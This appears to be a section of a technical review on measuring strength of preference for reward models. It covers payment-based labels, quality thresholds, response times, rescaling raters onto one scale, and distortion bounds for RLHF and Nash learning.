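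The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that $500 is worth 500 times as much as $1. This is a reasonable approximation between $1 and $5. But in Whitfill and Slocum's example, correcting the medical advice is worth 500 times as much as a minor improvement. A labeller who would pay $1 for the minor improvement would have to offer $500 for the correction, which is more than 33 hours' pay at the study's average wage of about $15 an hour. People with little money may well offer less, however much they care about the advice. It is also unclear whose money is at stake when a labeller values a better answer to a stranger's medical question.

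Whitfill and Slocum asked for some values as amounts of money, but they also tried setting one reference improvement at 1 and asking for the values of the others relative to it. The dataset combines both kinds of answer.

Before training, they divide each labeller's values by that labeller's standard deviation. They justify this with their result that multiplying all rewards by the same number changes nothing. But here each labeller's values get a different number. Suppose one labeller sees improvements worth $1 and $9, with a standard deviation of 4, and another sees improvements worth $1 and $3, with a standard deviation of 1. After the division, the first labeller's $1 improvement counts as 0.25 and the second's counts as 1. The first labeller may only have been given more serious prompts. (Whether such rescaling can ever make raters comparable is a separate question, which a later section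 takes up.)

Only one labeller judged each training item, so the training data contain no choice rates. They therefore can't show whether an improvement twice as large in JNDs, which measure how reliably people choose it, is also worth twice as much to them. On a small separate set, labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

Researchers could test this by extending the five-reply experiment, which has 100 judgments per pair, and asking the same raters on another day how much they would pay for each improvement. If the JND is a unit of value, payments should rise in proportion to the log-odds of choice. A curved relationship would be hard to interpret, because it could come from the link function or from how raters value money. But suppose a rater chooses a reply with a typo removed as reliably as one with a dose corrected, and would pay ten times as much for the corrected dose. No curve could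 fit both results, so either the choice rates or the payments must be wrong as a measure of value.

### Two quality thresholds

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses stated judgments to separate value from noise. It starts from Thurstone's law with independent impressions, in which each reply has its own average value r and noise s (Thurstone's dispersion). If reply A has a value of 1, reply B has a value of 0 and both have noise of 1, raters pick A 76% of the time. The rate is the same if A's value is 10 and both have noise of 10. Multiplying every value and noise level by the same number doesn't change any choice rate, so comparisons alone can't set the scale.

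Fang and colleagues add two questions about each reply on its own, for example whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Each question corresponds to a fixed threshold on the value scale, t₁ and t₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the pass rates, converted into standard deviations on the normal curve. Then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = t₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a reply passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. On the normal curve, 84% corresponds to one standard deviation above the middle and 50% to zero. The noise is the difference between the thresholds divided by the difference between these two positions, (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1, and the average value is 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.

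A rambling reply might also pass the higher threshold 50% of the time, but pass the lower one only 63% of the time. Its average value is also 1, but its noise is 3. Against a plain reply with a value of 0 and noise of 1, the first reply wins 76% of the time and the rambling one 62%. Bradley-Terry would give the rambling reply less than half the first reply's lead over the plain one, although the two have the same average value.

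The unit is now the distance between "acceptable" and "good", so it no longer depends on how consistently people choose. But the method assumes that this distance is the same for every prompt, so the step from acceptable to good counts as much for an email as for medical advice. This brings back the problem of comparing prompts. The formula also becomes unreliable for very good and very bad replies. A reply that passes the "acceptable" threshold 99% of the time and the "good" threshold 97% of the time has a value of 5.2, but raising the second rate to 98% raises the value to 8.5.

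In the experiments, the threshold labels came from AI models, not people. Fang and colleagues scored each reply with Skywork, an existing reward model, or with one of two DeepSeek models acting as judges, and placed the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of those scores. The unit therefore depends on how much the replies in the dataset vary, so a dataset with fewer bad replies would have a different unit. When the scores come from Skywork, the thresholds may also reflect choice data, since developers commonly train that kind of reward model with Bradley-Terry.

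The added labels improved accuracy in most cases. On RewardBench, the accuracy of a model trained on the MultiPref dataset rose from 71.7% with Bradley-Terry to 82.1% with Skywork's thresholds, but on a second benchmark the same change reduced accuracy from 59.3% to 56.3%. A model that estimated noise without thresholds did about as well as Bradley-Terry. The thresholds also made the estimated values and noise levels less correlated. In best-of-n selection, lowering the scores of replies with more estimated noise helped.

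These gains could come from separating value from noise, or from learning the external scores that a stronger model gave each reply. The main baselines didn't use those scores, so the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Labels from people would make the method more useful here, because they could be compared directly with choices. If pass rates imply values of 1 and 0 for two replies, each with noise of 1, raters who compare the replies should pick the higher-valued one 76% of the time. They might well pick it more often, because a rater's changing moods add noise to the pass rates but largely cancel out in a comparison.

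## Whether response times and ease of comparison reveal strength of preference

Asking raters what an improvement is worth makes the task longer, but recording how long they take to choose adds almost no work. People usually choose quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the options are close, so response times might show how strong a preference is. They do add some information to the choices, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect them to distinguish a small difference from a large one that raters have trouble seeing.

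### Why clear choices are quick

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model. A rater comparing replies A and B gathers evidence over time, and each piece favours one reply or the other, partly at random. Evidence for A raises a running total that starts at zero, and evidence for B lowers it. The rater picks A if the total first reaches an upper bound, and B if it first reaches a lower bound equally far from zero. The drift is the total's average change per second. A large drift takes the total to the correct bound quickly and almost every time, while a small drift makes choices slower and less accurate.

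Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain that this model gives the same choice rates as Bradley-Terry:

log-odds of choosing A = 2 × bound × drift

The average time follows from a short argument. If the rater picks A at rate p, the total ends on average at bound × (2p − 1). It moves at the speed of the drift, so

average time = bound × (2p − 1) / drift

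The table shows the result for a bound of 1, with an evenly matched pair taking one unit of time.

| Choice rate | JNDs | Drift | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 2.30 | 0.43 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 3.45 | 0.29 |

The choice rate rises by less than one percentage point between the last two rows, but the response time falls by about a third. Response times could therefore be most useful for large differences, where choice rates provide the least information.

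Response times can also separate a rater's caution (the bound) from drift. Suppose Ana and Ben both pick the warm reply 75% of the time, but Ben takes four times as long. In the model, his bound is twice hers and his drift is half hers. Their choices alone would not show this, because they determine the product of bound and drift, which is the same for both raters.

Echenique and colleagues treat the drift as the difference in value itself. But a rater may extract evidence more easily from some pairs than from others, in which case

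drift = ease × (v(A) − v(B))

and the sensitivity b is 2 × bound × ease. Times reveal the bound, but they leave ease and value multiplied together. In the earlier example, slightly clearer wording and a correct dose that raters would have to look up both had log-odds of 0.2. If the bound is 1 for both pairs, both have a drift of 0.1. Raters would then take equally long over them, so the times could not show which difference was small and which was hidden.

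### Recovering preferences without assuming a noise distribution

Even the order of two options is uncertain if the noise in a person's choices can take any shape. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives the example of a person choosing between $1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of $20. The person's attitude to risk varies from day to day, and they take the certain dollar 60% of the time. But on days when they prefer the lottery, their preference can be much stronger, so the lottery's average utility is slightly higher, and assuming symmetric noise would give the wrong order.

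Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that a larger momentary difference in utility produces a faster choice. They prove that A is at least as good as B on average if, by every possible deadline, the person has chosen A at least as often as B. For example, if A wins 60 of 100 trials and leads among the choices made within two seconds, five seconds and every other time limit, the person prefers A. If B leads among the fastest choices, the theorem doesn't establish which option the person prefers, because those choices may reflect a few large differences in B's favour. In the lottery example, the fastest fifth of choices would all be for the lottery, so an analyst would have reason not to trust the 60%.

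The drift-diffusion model always produces data that meet this condition, even if the bounds move closer together as the person loses patience. So do the standard models with symmetric noise. For models like Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's, the result still holds when there are random delays unrelated to the options, such as those caused by a phone ringing.

If the noise is symmetric, response times also show which differences between options are larger. If a rater picks A over C in 80% of comparisons, the relevant time is the one by which the fastest quarter (20/80) of the A choices are complete. If the rater picks B over C in 60% of comparisons, it is the time by which the fastest two thirds (40/60) of the B choices are complete. If the first time is shorter, A beats C by more than B does. Average times could give the wrong answer. As in Suppes and Winet's example of the toaster and the waffle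 iron, knowing which differences are larger is enough for a cardinal scale if there are enough options.

If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, times can predict the choice rate for a pair the rater has not seen. Suppose the rater picks B over C 75% of the time, and two thirds of those B choices take at most six seconds. The rater also picks A over C 90% of the time, and five sixths of those A choices take at most six seconds. The predicted rate for A over B is then

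90% × 5/6 = 75%

A researcher could use this to run the earlier additivity test on three replies without choosing a link function. In the version published in 2021, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say their tools gave remarkably accurate predictions.

Using response times to compare differences in value across pairs requires that the same momentary difference lead to an equally fast choice in every pair. Obvious improvements may violate this assumption. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that when one option is plainly better in every respect, people choose it quickly and accurately even if it is only slightly better. Removing a typo from a reply is an improvement of this kind. The theorem about order would still identify the better reply, but the method for ranking differences would count the quick, nearly unanimous choice as evidence of a large difference in value.

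### Twenty-five people comparing bars

To test whether response times carry information about the size of a difference, researchers need to know that size in advance. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so each pair had a known difference of zero to three levels.

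Sensitivity varied sixfold across people. The log-odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 per level for the least sensitive person and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. When the bars differed by one level, the first person would be right about 61% of the time and the second about 94%. The same physical difference was therefore 0.4 JNDs for the first person and 2.5 JNDs for the second.

Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when the difference between them was largest. Xing also found that a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, about 350 times as much as the choice did.

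One response time still supplies less than 2% of the information needed to identify the size, which would take about 2 bits if the seven possible settings (three levels in favour of either bar, and a tie) were equally common. A single choice also looks especially uninformative here because the calculation ignores which answer was correct. At the average sensitivity, knowing whether a choice was right would give about 0.12 bits about the size, more than three times as much as the response time. Most chatbot replies have no answer key, but a reward model trained on many similar pairs may partly make up for that.

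Xing also found that looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one level of real difference between the bars. Attention may have changed the choice, or people may have looked longer at the bar they were already going to choose.

Xing argues that developers need response times to tell a near-tie from a large difference that raters fail to detect. The experiment with bars can't test this because smaller differences in angle were always harder to notice, so no large difference in value was hard to see. Xing acknowledges that the task measured perception rather than preference, and that response time depends on difficulty.

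### ResponseRank

A developer who wants to use response times in training has to account for some raters being slower than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares times only within groups where they should mean roughly the same thing, such as comparisons by one rater. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. Because it uses only the order of the times, a rater who takes twice as long over everything causes no problem.

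The training loss treats the ranking as a series of draws. The chance that a comparison comes next is

exp(its reward gap) / sum of exp(reward gap) over everything not yet ranked

Each ranking ends with a dummy item whose gap is fixed at zero, so every chosen reply should score above its rival. If three comparisons have gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the chances of drawing the correct item at each successive step are 50%, 51% and 62%. Training increases the product of these chances. If a group has only one comparison, the only draw is between it and the dummy, and the loss becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

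Kaufmann and colleagues also propose the Pearson Distance Correlation to measure whether a reward model has learned the sizes of the gaps between items. It takes random pairs of items and correlates the absolute gaps in true value with the absolute gaps in predicted reward. Suppose three replies have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and a reward model gives them 0, 2 and 3. The order is right, but the correlation is only 0.5 because the model makes the lower gap larger than the upper one. Rewards of 0, 10 and 30 would score a perfect 1. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 would too, even though they put every pair in the wrong order, so the measure is useful only alongside ordinary accuracy.

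This measure requires the true values, which Kaufmann and colleagues had in simulations. They generated choices and response times from known utilities, in one case with the drift-diffusion model, and gave each group its own speed. ResponseRank recovered the sizes of the utility gaps better than Bradley-Terry and matched its performance with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the times removed much of the advantage. A rival method that converted times into gaps with a fixed formula did worse than Bradley-Terry because it ignored the groups' different speeds. The simulations show that the method works if raters choose faster when their preferences are stronger, but they can't show that real raters do.

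The test on real data was less encouraging for response times. MultiPref contains comparisons of chatbot replies by 227 crowdworkers, with four judgments per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signals of strength:

| Signal | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four raters | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
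| Real response times | Poor; not a useful signal in this dataset |

The researchers grouped the response times by rater and by text length, but the times still weren't useful. They suggest that this is because the times included more than the comparison itself, since raters also had to grade the preference, judge several categories and write justifications.

The successful signal was a choice rate estimated roughly from four people's choices. It may well have helped the reward model learn which comparisons were reliable, but it does not measure strength of preference independently of discriminability. RewardBench 2 also tests only how the reward model orders the replies.

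Kaufmann and colleagues also trained simulated robots and a simulated car, using differences in the tasks' true scores as the strength signal instead of human judgments. Both the reward models and the resulting behaviour generally improved, but the experiments were small and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

### Asking which pair is easier

A developer can ask people which comparisons are easier instead of inferring it from response times. *Comparing Comparisons*, a workshop paper on learning from human feedback, proposes doing this with a distinguishability query. A person sees two pairs of trajectories (recorded stretches of a system's behaviour), says which pair is easier to compare, and then chooses the better trajectory in that pair. The person doesn't have to choose between the options in the harder pair, which should make the task less tiring. In experiments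 on standard benchmarks, the method showed potential for learning from less data.

If ease of comparison depends only on the size of the difference, each answer about which pair is easier to compare shows which difference is larger, and enough answers determine a cardinal scale. This assumption may be reasonable for two runs of a walking robot, where a more obvious difference in gait is often a bigger one. For chatbot replies, Shubatt and Yang's work suggests that ease also depends on how similar the options are. A rater will probably find two replies that differ by one typo easier to compare than two long replies with different drug doses. The rater's answer would then imply that the typo is the larger difference.

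The developer could avoid this by changing the question slightly, to ask which improvement matters more, as Suppes and Winet did with household appliances. But raters would then have to understand both pairs and could no longer skip the harder one.

### What else takes time

People comparing chatbot replies probably spend most of their response time reading. In Xing's data, the average times for the easiest and hardest bars differed by about 0.8 seconds, which is roughly how long it takes to read three words at 240 words a minute. Decisions about replies may take longer and vary more, but the time spent reading a few extra sentences could still hide the effect of difficulty on response time.

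Echenique and colleagues show that if reading adds the same delay to every response and the analyst ignores it, their basic estimate of the bound grows without limit as the amount of data increases. They give a correction for a fixed delay, but a varying delay is harder to remove. For long replies, they suggest adding difficulty as a feature in the drift. However, difficulty should shrink the drift whichever reply is better, whereas an added feature pushes it towards one reply.

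Fatigue can make a preference look stronger to anyone who judges it only by response times. Suppose a rater with a bound of 1 picks the better reply 90% of the time. If fatigue halves the bound, the choice rate falls to 75% and the average response time falls by more than two thirds. The drift-diffusion model can correct for this by using the choices as well, and it gives the same drift before and after. But if fatigue makes the rater absorb less from each sentence, the drift falls, and the difference in value between the replies appears to shrink.

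Differences in caution between raters cause a similar problem. Echenique and colleagues assume that all raters have the same bound. If bounds vary, their method estimates the lowest one in the group, so a few hasty raters can determine the estimate for everyone. They recommend estimating separate bounds for groups that use different tasks or interfaces. Their test on real people used choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later, which take little reading.

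Raters can also take longer when a comparison matters more. A conscientious rater may spend ten minutes checking a medical answer because a mistake would be serious, but only ten seconds judging the tone of an email. The longer response time then goes with the larger difference in value, contrary to the assumption in ResponseRank.

The most worrying case is when raters miss a flaw and choose quickly. Suppose the reply with the wrong dose is also better written. The rater notices the writing, gathers evidence for that reply at a steady rate, and picks it in a few seconds. The speed and consistency of the choice both suggest a strong preference for the worse reply. Response times could still be useful as a warning. If raters approve a long medical answer faster than anyone could read it, the developer has good reason to discard the label or ask for a proper check.

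### Annotation data that would settle the question

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that times are almost free to collect and don't disrupt the rater. Xing says that annotation platforms typically record them already, although Echenique and colleagues say that standard alignment datasets don't include them (MultiPref is an exception). Releasing the logs would help, but logs contain no independent measure of value. An experiment would need pairs in which value and ease vary separately:

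| What makes one reply better | Difference in value | Easy to notice? | Time, if it follows value | Time, if it follows ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obvious spelling error | Small | Yes | Long | Short |
| No obviously dangerous advice | Large | Yes | Short | Short |
| Slightly clearer wording | Small | No | Long | Long |
| A correct dose | Large | No | Short | Long |

The replies in all four pairs should be about the same length, and the same raters should judge all four pairs. The software should record the first choice before asking for grades or reasons, and log scrolling so that researchers can estimate reading time. Raters should judge each kind of pair many times with different texts, because someone who recognises a pair will answer faster. In a later session, an expert should explain every flaw, and the raters should say how much each improvement is worth to them.

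The two easy pairs are the simplest test. If raters choose the correct spelling and the safe advice equally fast, but later value the safe advice a hundred times more, response time misses this difference in value, just as choice rate does. If they choose the safe advice reliably faster, even when the two errors are equally easy to spot, response time adds information about value. For the hard pairs, half the raters could get a note on the correct dose before choosing. If the note makes their choices faster and more consistent while the stated value of the correct dose stays the same, the earlier slow times came from difficulty rather than weak preference.

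## Whether different raters can be put on one scale

Even if payments or response times gave a reliable scale for each rater, a developer training one model on many raters would still have to decide how many units on Ana's scale equal one unit on Ben's. Edgeworth proposed counting one just-noticeable difference (JND) equally for everyone. Other methods equate a different quantity across raters, and the choice of method can change which reply ranks highest.

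### Sensitivity, scale use and taste

Two raters, Ana and Ben, may differ in sensitivity, scale use or taste. Ben is less sensitive if he holds the same opinions as Ana but picks his preferred reply less consistently, perhaps because he is tired or reads fast. He may instead be just as consistent but use the scale differently, giving 4s and 5s out of 7 where she gives 2s and 6s. Or his taste may differ, so that he likes blunt replies more than she does. A developer can discount Ben's noise and stretch his scores, but his taste isn't an error, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give it relative to Ana's.

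The data often don't show why two raters' scores differ. If Ana scores the warm reply 6 and the blunt one 3, and Ben gives both a 5, he may be avoiding the ends of the scale, reading carelessly, or indifferent between the two replies.

Plain choices avoid the problem of scale use, but they don't reveal whether a rater has high sensitivity, b, or strong preferences. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity for players in a game, where misjudging how noisy the players are biases the size of the estimated rewards. Each remedy adds an assumption about what raters have in common.

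### Pooling raters who agree

Differences in sensitivity cause errors even when raters agree completely about value. Suppose two raters, one with a sensitivity b of 2 and the other with 0.5, judge two pairs of replies. Both value the improvement in the first pair at 1 and in the second at 3. The developer pools an equal number of choices from each rater and fits a Bradley-Terry model.

| | True gap of 1 | True gap of 3 |
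|---|---|---|
| Careful rater (b = 2) picks the better reply | 88% | 99.8% |
| Careless rater (b = 0.5) picks the better reply | 62% | 82% |
| Pooled rate | 75% | 91% |
| Fitted gap | 1.11 | 2.28 |

The second improvement is worth three times as much as the first, but the fitted gap is only 2.1 times as large. Fitting either rater alone would give the correct ratio. The careful rater is already near 100% on the second pair and can't raise the pooled rate much further, so the careless rater largely determines how fast the fitted gap grows. A true gap of 10 would give a fitted gap of 5.7.

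The pooled choices also fail the additivity test, although each rater's own choices would pass it. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 3, adding the fitted gaps gives a predicted rate of 97% for choosing A over C, but the pooled rate is 94%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a family of models can explain every individual's choices without explaining the population's.

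The order of the gaps stays the same here because both raters judged both pairs. With one label per item, raters often judge different pairs. If the careful rater judges only the first pair, its gap is 2 in log-odds, and if the careless rater judges only the second, its gap is 1.5. The smaller improvement then gets the larger reward gap. This could easily happen if a developer sends short emails to one group of contractors and long medical answers to another.

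### Models of rater quality

If raters agree about value, the developer can estimate how reliable each one is. In the example, the careful rater's log-odds are 2 and 6 on the two pairs, and the careless rater's are 0.5 and 1.5. If the two share the same values, the careful rater must be four times as sensitive, and the developer can correct for that before combining their ratings.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use a model of this kind, with guessing in place of low sensitivity. Every item has one score that all raters share. Rater r follows those scores with probability q and flips a coin otherwise:

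P(A over B) = q × P(A over B under Bradley-Terry) + (1 − q) × 1/2

A rater with a q of 0.6 therefore picks the better item at most 80% of the time, however obvious the difference is, while a rater with a low b would approach 100% as the difference grows. Judgments of very easy pairs could show which description fits a particular rater.

The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each choice is to have been informed, given the current scores and the rater's current quality, and updating the scores and qualities using those probabilities as weights. For a rater with a q of 0.5, a choice that the current scores make 90% likely has a 64% chance of being informed, while a choice that they make 10% likely has a 17% chance. Raters who repeatedly go against the consensus therefore lose influence.

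Aczel and colleagues tested the model on comparisons of compressed images by raters who had not passed a visual screening. They resampled the raters many times and checked how often each method picked the same best system as an official leaderboard. Their model did so 61% of the time, while a Bradley-Terry model that ignored rater quality managed 24%. Among screened raters, both models were right about 99% of the time or more. On two sets of chatbot comparisons the advantage was about one percentage point on one and nothing on the other. (Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image study.)

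Assuming shared scores is reasonable for image quality, but the model can't represent differences in taste. Some of the unscreened raters disagreed with the majority more than half the time, and because q can't fall below zero, the model can only treat them as guessing. Those raters may have been careless, but if a fifth of a chatbot's users consistently preferred blunt replies, the same method would classify them as poor raters too, and the reward model would learn the majority's taste more confidently.

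### Equal weights, equal spreads and shared anchors

When tastes differ, the developer needs a scale for each person. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe each person by a temperature, 1/b, and by weights on several qualities of a reply, such as accuracy and brevity. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.

Suppose Ana's log-odds rise by 3 for each unit of accuracy and by 1 for each unit of brevity, while Ben's rise by 0.3 and 0.1. If each rater's weights are scaled to sum to 1, both get 0.75 and 0.25, and the tenfold difference between them appears only in the temperature, which is 0.25 for Ana and 2.5 for Ben. This method describes Ben correctly if he is distracted, but if he just cares less about the replies, it treats his lack of interest as noise.

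Shen and colleagues don't need to put different raters on one scale, because they combine specialised models into a separate model for each person, which requires only the trade-offs that person makes. They used AI models to simulate the people. With 100 choices per person, the personalised model beat an equal mixture of the specialised models in 64% to 92% of decided comparisons across three tasks. Giving different people different replies avoids much of the problem of comparing them, but a developer still has to decide whose preferences count when some behaviour must be the same for everyone.

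Dividing by each rater's standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did with payments, makes the typical difference the same size for every rater, even if one rater happened to see more serious prompts.

Shared anchor items would fix that particular fault. All raters judge the same few replies in addition to their other work, and the developer sets the distance between two of these anchors to 1 for everyone. Suppose Ana scores the anchors 2 and 6, and Ben scores them 4 and 5. Ana's 5 for a new reply and Ben's 4.75 are then both 0.75 of the way from the lower anchor to the higher. The developer can also use choices, by measuring each rater's gaps in JNDs and dividing them by that rater's gap between the anchors. The two-threshold method described earlier works similarly, with "acceptable" and "good" as the fixed points.

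Anchors correct for differences in how raters use the scale if the gap between the anchors matters equally to everyone. A reply that gives a lethal dose and one that gives the right dose might be reasonable anchors, since few people would be indifferent between them. A warm reply and a blunt one would be bad anchors if Ana cares more about warmth than Ben does, because rescaling their ratings to make the gap equal would erase the difference the developer wanted to measure.

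### How the unit decides the winner

The choice of rule matters most when raters want different things. For example, one rater values replies X, Y and Z at 0, 3 and 4 JNDs, and a second values them at 1, 0.6 and 0. Their rankings are opposite, so counting preferences produces a tie on every pair. The table shows the sums of their values under three rules.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
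| Add the JNDs | 1 | 3.6 | 4 | Z |
| Give both raters a range of 1, then add | 1 | 1.35 | 1 | Y |
| Give both raters a standard deviation of 1, then add | 2.43 | 3.23 | 2.35 | Y |

Adding just-noticeable differences (JNDs) across raters selects Z because the first rater detects four steps between the best and worst replies and the second detects only one. This method relies on Edgeworth's moral judgment that every JND counts equally, whoever detects it. It therefore gives the first rater four times the weight, whether that rater cares more about the replies or reads them more carefully.

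Equalising the ranges gives the gap between each rater's best and worst replies the same weight, much as each citizen gets one vote. It selects the compromise, Y, which both raters place more than halfway up their range. However, it also counts a trivial preference as much as a serious one. If X, Y and Z were medical answers and the second rater's preference was only about formatting, few people would defend choosing Y.

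Equalising the standard deviations makes each rater's typical difference count the same. It gives nearly the same totals for X and Z here, but it treats raters differently when their ratings are distributed differently. If a rater finds one reply terrible and the rest about equal, the range of their ratings depends entirely on the terrible reply, while the standard deviation also depends on the number of other replies.

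With either kind of rescaling, adding a reply that isn't selected can change the outcome. Suppose a fourth reply, W, has a value of 4 for the first rater and −9 for the second. The second rater's range is now 10, so X, Y and Z rescale to 1, 0.96 and 0.9. The totals are 1 for X, 1.71 for Y, 1.9 for Z and 1 for W, so the rule now selects Z. Equalising standard deviations also switches the choice to Z. The second rater has lost influence over the first three replies by strongly disliking a fourth. Adding JNDs avoids this problem because W doesn't change either rater's count of the steps between Y and Z.

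Multiplying the raters' values instead of adding them seems to avoid choosing a unit, because doubling one person's values doubles every reply's product and leaves the ranking unchanged. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses this rule, which economists call Nash welfare, as a way to favour broad approval. With two people, a reply worth 2 to each has the same average as a reply worth 3 to one and 1 to the other, but the first has a product of 4 and the second has a product of 3. In the example of X, Y and Z, Y has a product of 1.8 and the other two have zero.

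But the product depends on the zero point, which choices don't reveal. Adding 10 to all of the first rater's values leaves every choice rate the same but changes the products to 10, 7.8 and 0, so X wins. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, is the only kind of combination that picks the same best model for every set of rewards consistent with the choices. A developer with only choice data therefore has reason to use a weighted sum, but has to get the weights from another source.

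### How much raters differ in practice

In Xing's data on tilted bars, sensitivity varied sixfold from person to person. Scale use is harder to measure, but researchers can compare raters who scored the same items in datasets with individual scores, such as PRISM and PluriHarms. If Ben's score is always about 3 plus 0.4 times Ana's, a difference in scale use is a natural explanation, though he might instead care 0.4 times as much as she does. If he ranks the items differently, rescaling can't reconcile the two sets of scores.

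Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent PluriHarms raters gave higher harm scores. Those raters may use higher numbers for the same opinion or may be more cautious, which makes it difficult to put them on the same scale as other raters. A single correction per rater also wouldn't help with people who give identical replies different scores, as some did in PRISM.

Grant reviewing provides a much larger sample of people scoring the same things. Svege (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders and found that stable tendencies of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the disagreement. The application accounted for 24.1%, since some applications divide reviewers more than others, and 55.2% was residual variation. The average intraclass correlation, roughly the share of score variation that reflects differences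 between applications, ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 across funders.

If reviewers differed mainly in harshness, the same people should have given unusually high or low scores on one application after another. The 3.1% suggests that rescaling each reviewer's scores would remove little of the disagreement, though it is a share of that disagreement and not of the variation in scores. Svege expects clearer criteria and more structured reviews to help more than changing reviewers' behaviour alone. Grant reviewers' standards are probably also more alike than those of contractors or members of the public who score chatbot replies. Close agreement on scores also wouldn't show that a 6 means the same amount of merit to two reviewers.

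Happiness research also faces that last problem. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* describes a pilot survey on whether one person's 6 out of 10 means the same as another's. Philanthropists and governments have to assume it does when they use such ratings. Ng (1996), in *Happiness surveys*, tried to calibrate the answers with a questionnaire based on just-perceivable increments of pleasure and pain. For example, two people who both report a 7 might place themselves 20 and 5 increments above neutral. On Ng's unit, the first is four times as far above neutral as the second.

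Ng's respondents also compared the new questionnaire with a traditional one, and Ng took their answers as evidence that the new one is better. The respondents could judge whether the questions made sense to them, but not whether their increments were the same size as other people's. Raters could answer similar questions about replies, and a small sample might be enough to show how differently people use a seven-point scale. But we would still be assuming, as Edgeworth did, that everyone's increments should count equally.

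### Average welfare when tastes differ

Recent research tests whether these problems cancel out over a large population, so that training on pooled choices produces a model that is good for users on average. It uses a measure called distortion, which is the average value of the best possible model divided by the average value of the model that training produces. A distortion of 2 means that users get, on average, half the value they could have had.

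*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user gives every reply a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between replies according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the same sensitivity b for everyone. Users' tastes can differ in any way. The developer sees as many comparisons as needed, but only one from each user.

In this example, b is 5. Of 100 users, 20 value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, and the other 80 value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The first group picks A 99% of the time and the second picks it 38% of the time, so the pooled choices split evenly. But A is worth 0.2 on average and B only 0.08. A population in which everyone is indifferent would produce the same split, so no analysis of the pooled choices can show that A is 2.5 times as good.

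This happens because the link function is curved. A gap of 1 is ten times a gap of 0.1, but it moves the choice rate only four times as far from 50%. Halpern and colleagues note that pooled choices can reliably identify the better reply only if the link function is linear.

Gölz and colleagues turn this into a limit on every method. Suppose there are many replies, and all except A are like B. The population can be balanced so that every pair splits evenly, and a developer can then only guess which reply is A. By choosing the groups to make this as costly as possible, they show that no method can guarantee a distortion below

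(b / 2) × (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b))

| b | Choice rate for a gap of 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable. When b is small, the relevant part of the curve is nearly straight, so pooled choice rates are almost proportional to average differences in value, though measuring them takes many more comparisons. When b is large, someone who slightly prefers B votes for it almost as consistently as someone who strongly prefers A votes for A. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that perfectly reliable choices no longer show how strong a preference is.

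Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. The proof takes only a few lines. The link function lies between two straight lines, which gives

win rate − 1/2 ≤ (b / 4) × (average value of the Nash model) − (s − 1/2) × (average value of its rival)

where s is the choice rate for a gap of 1. The Nash model wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the model with the highest average value, so the right-hand side can't be negative. The best model's average value is therefore at most (b / 4) / (s − 1/2) times the Nash model's, which is the same expression as the lower limit.

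RLHF can do much worse when training has to keep the model close to its starting point. A simplified version of Gölz and colleagues' example, again with b = 5, has three replies.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Value to 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| How often it beats C | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

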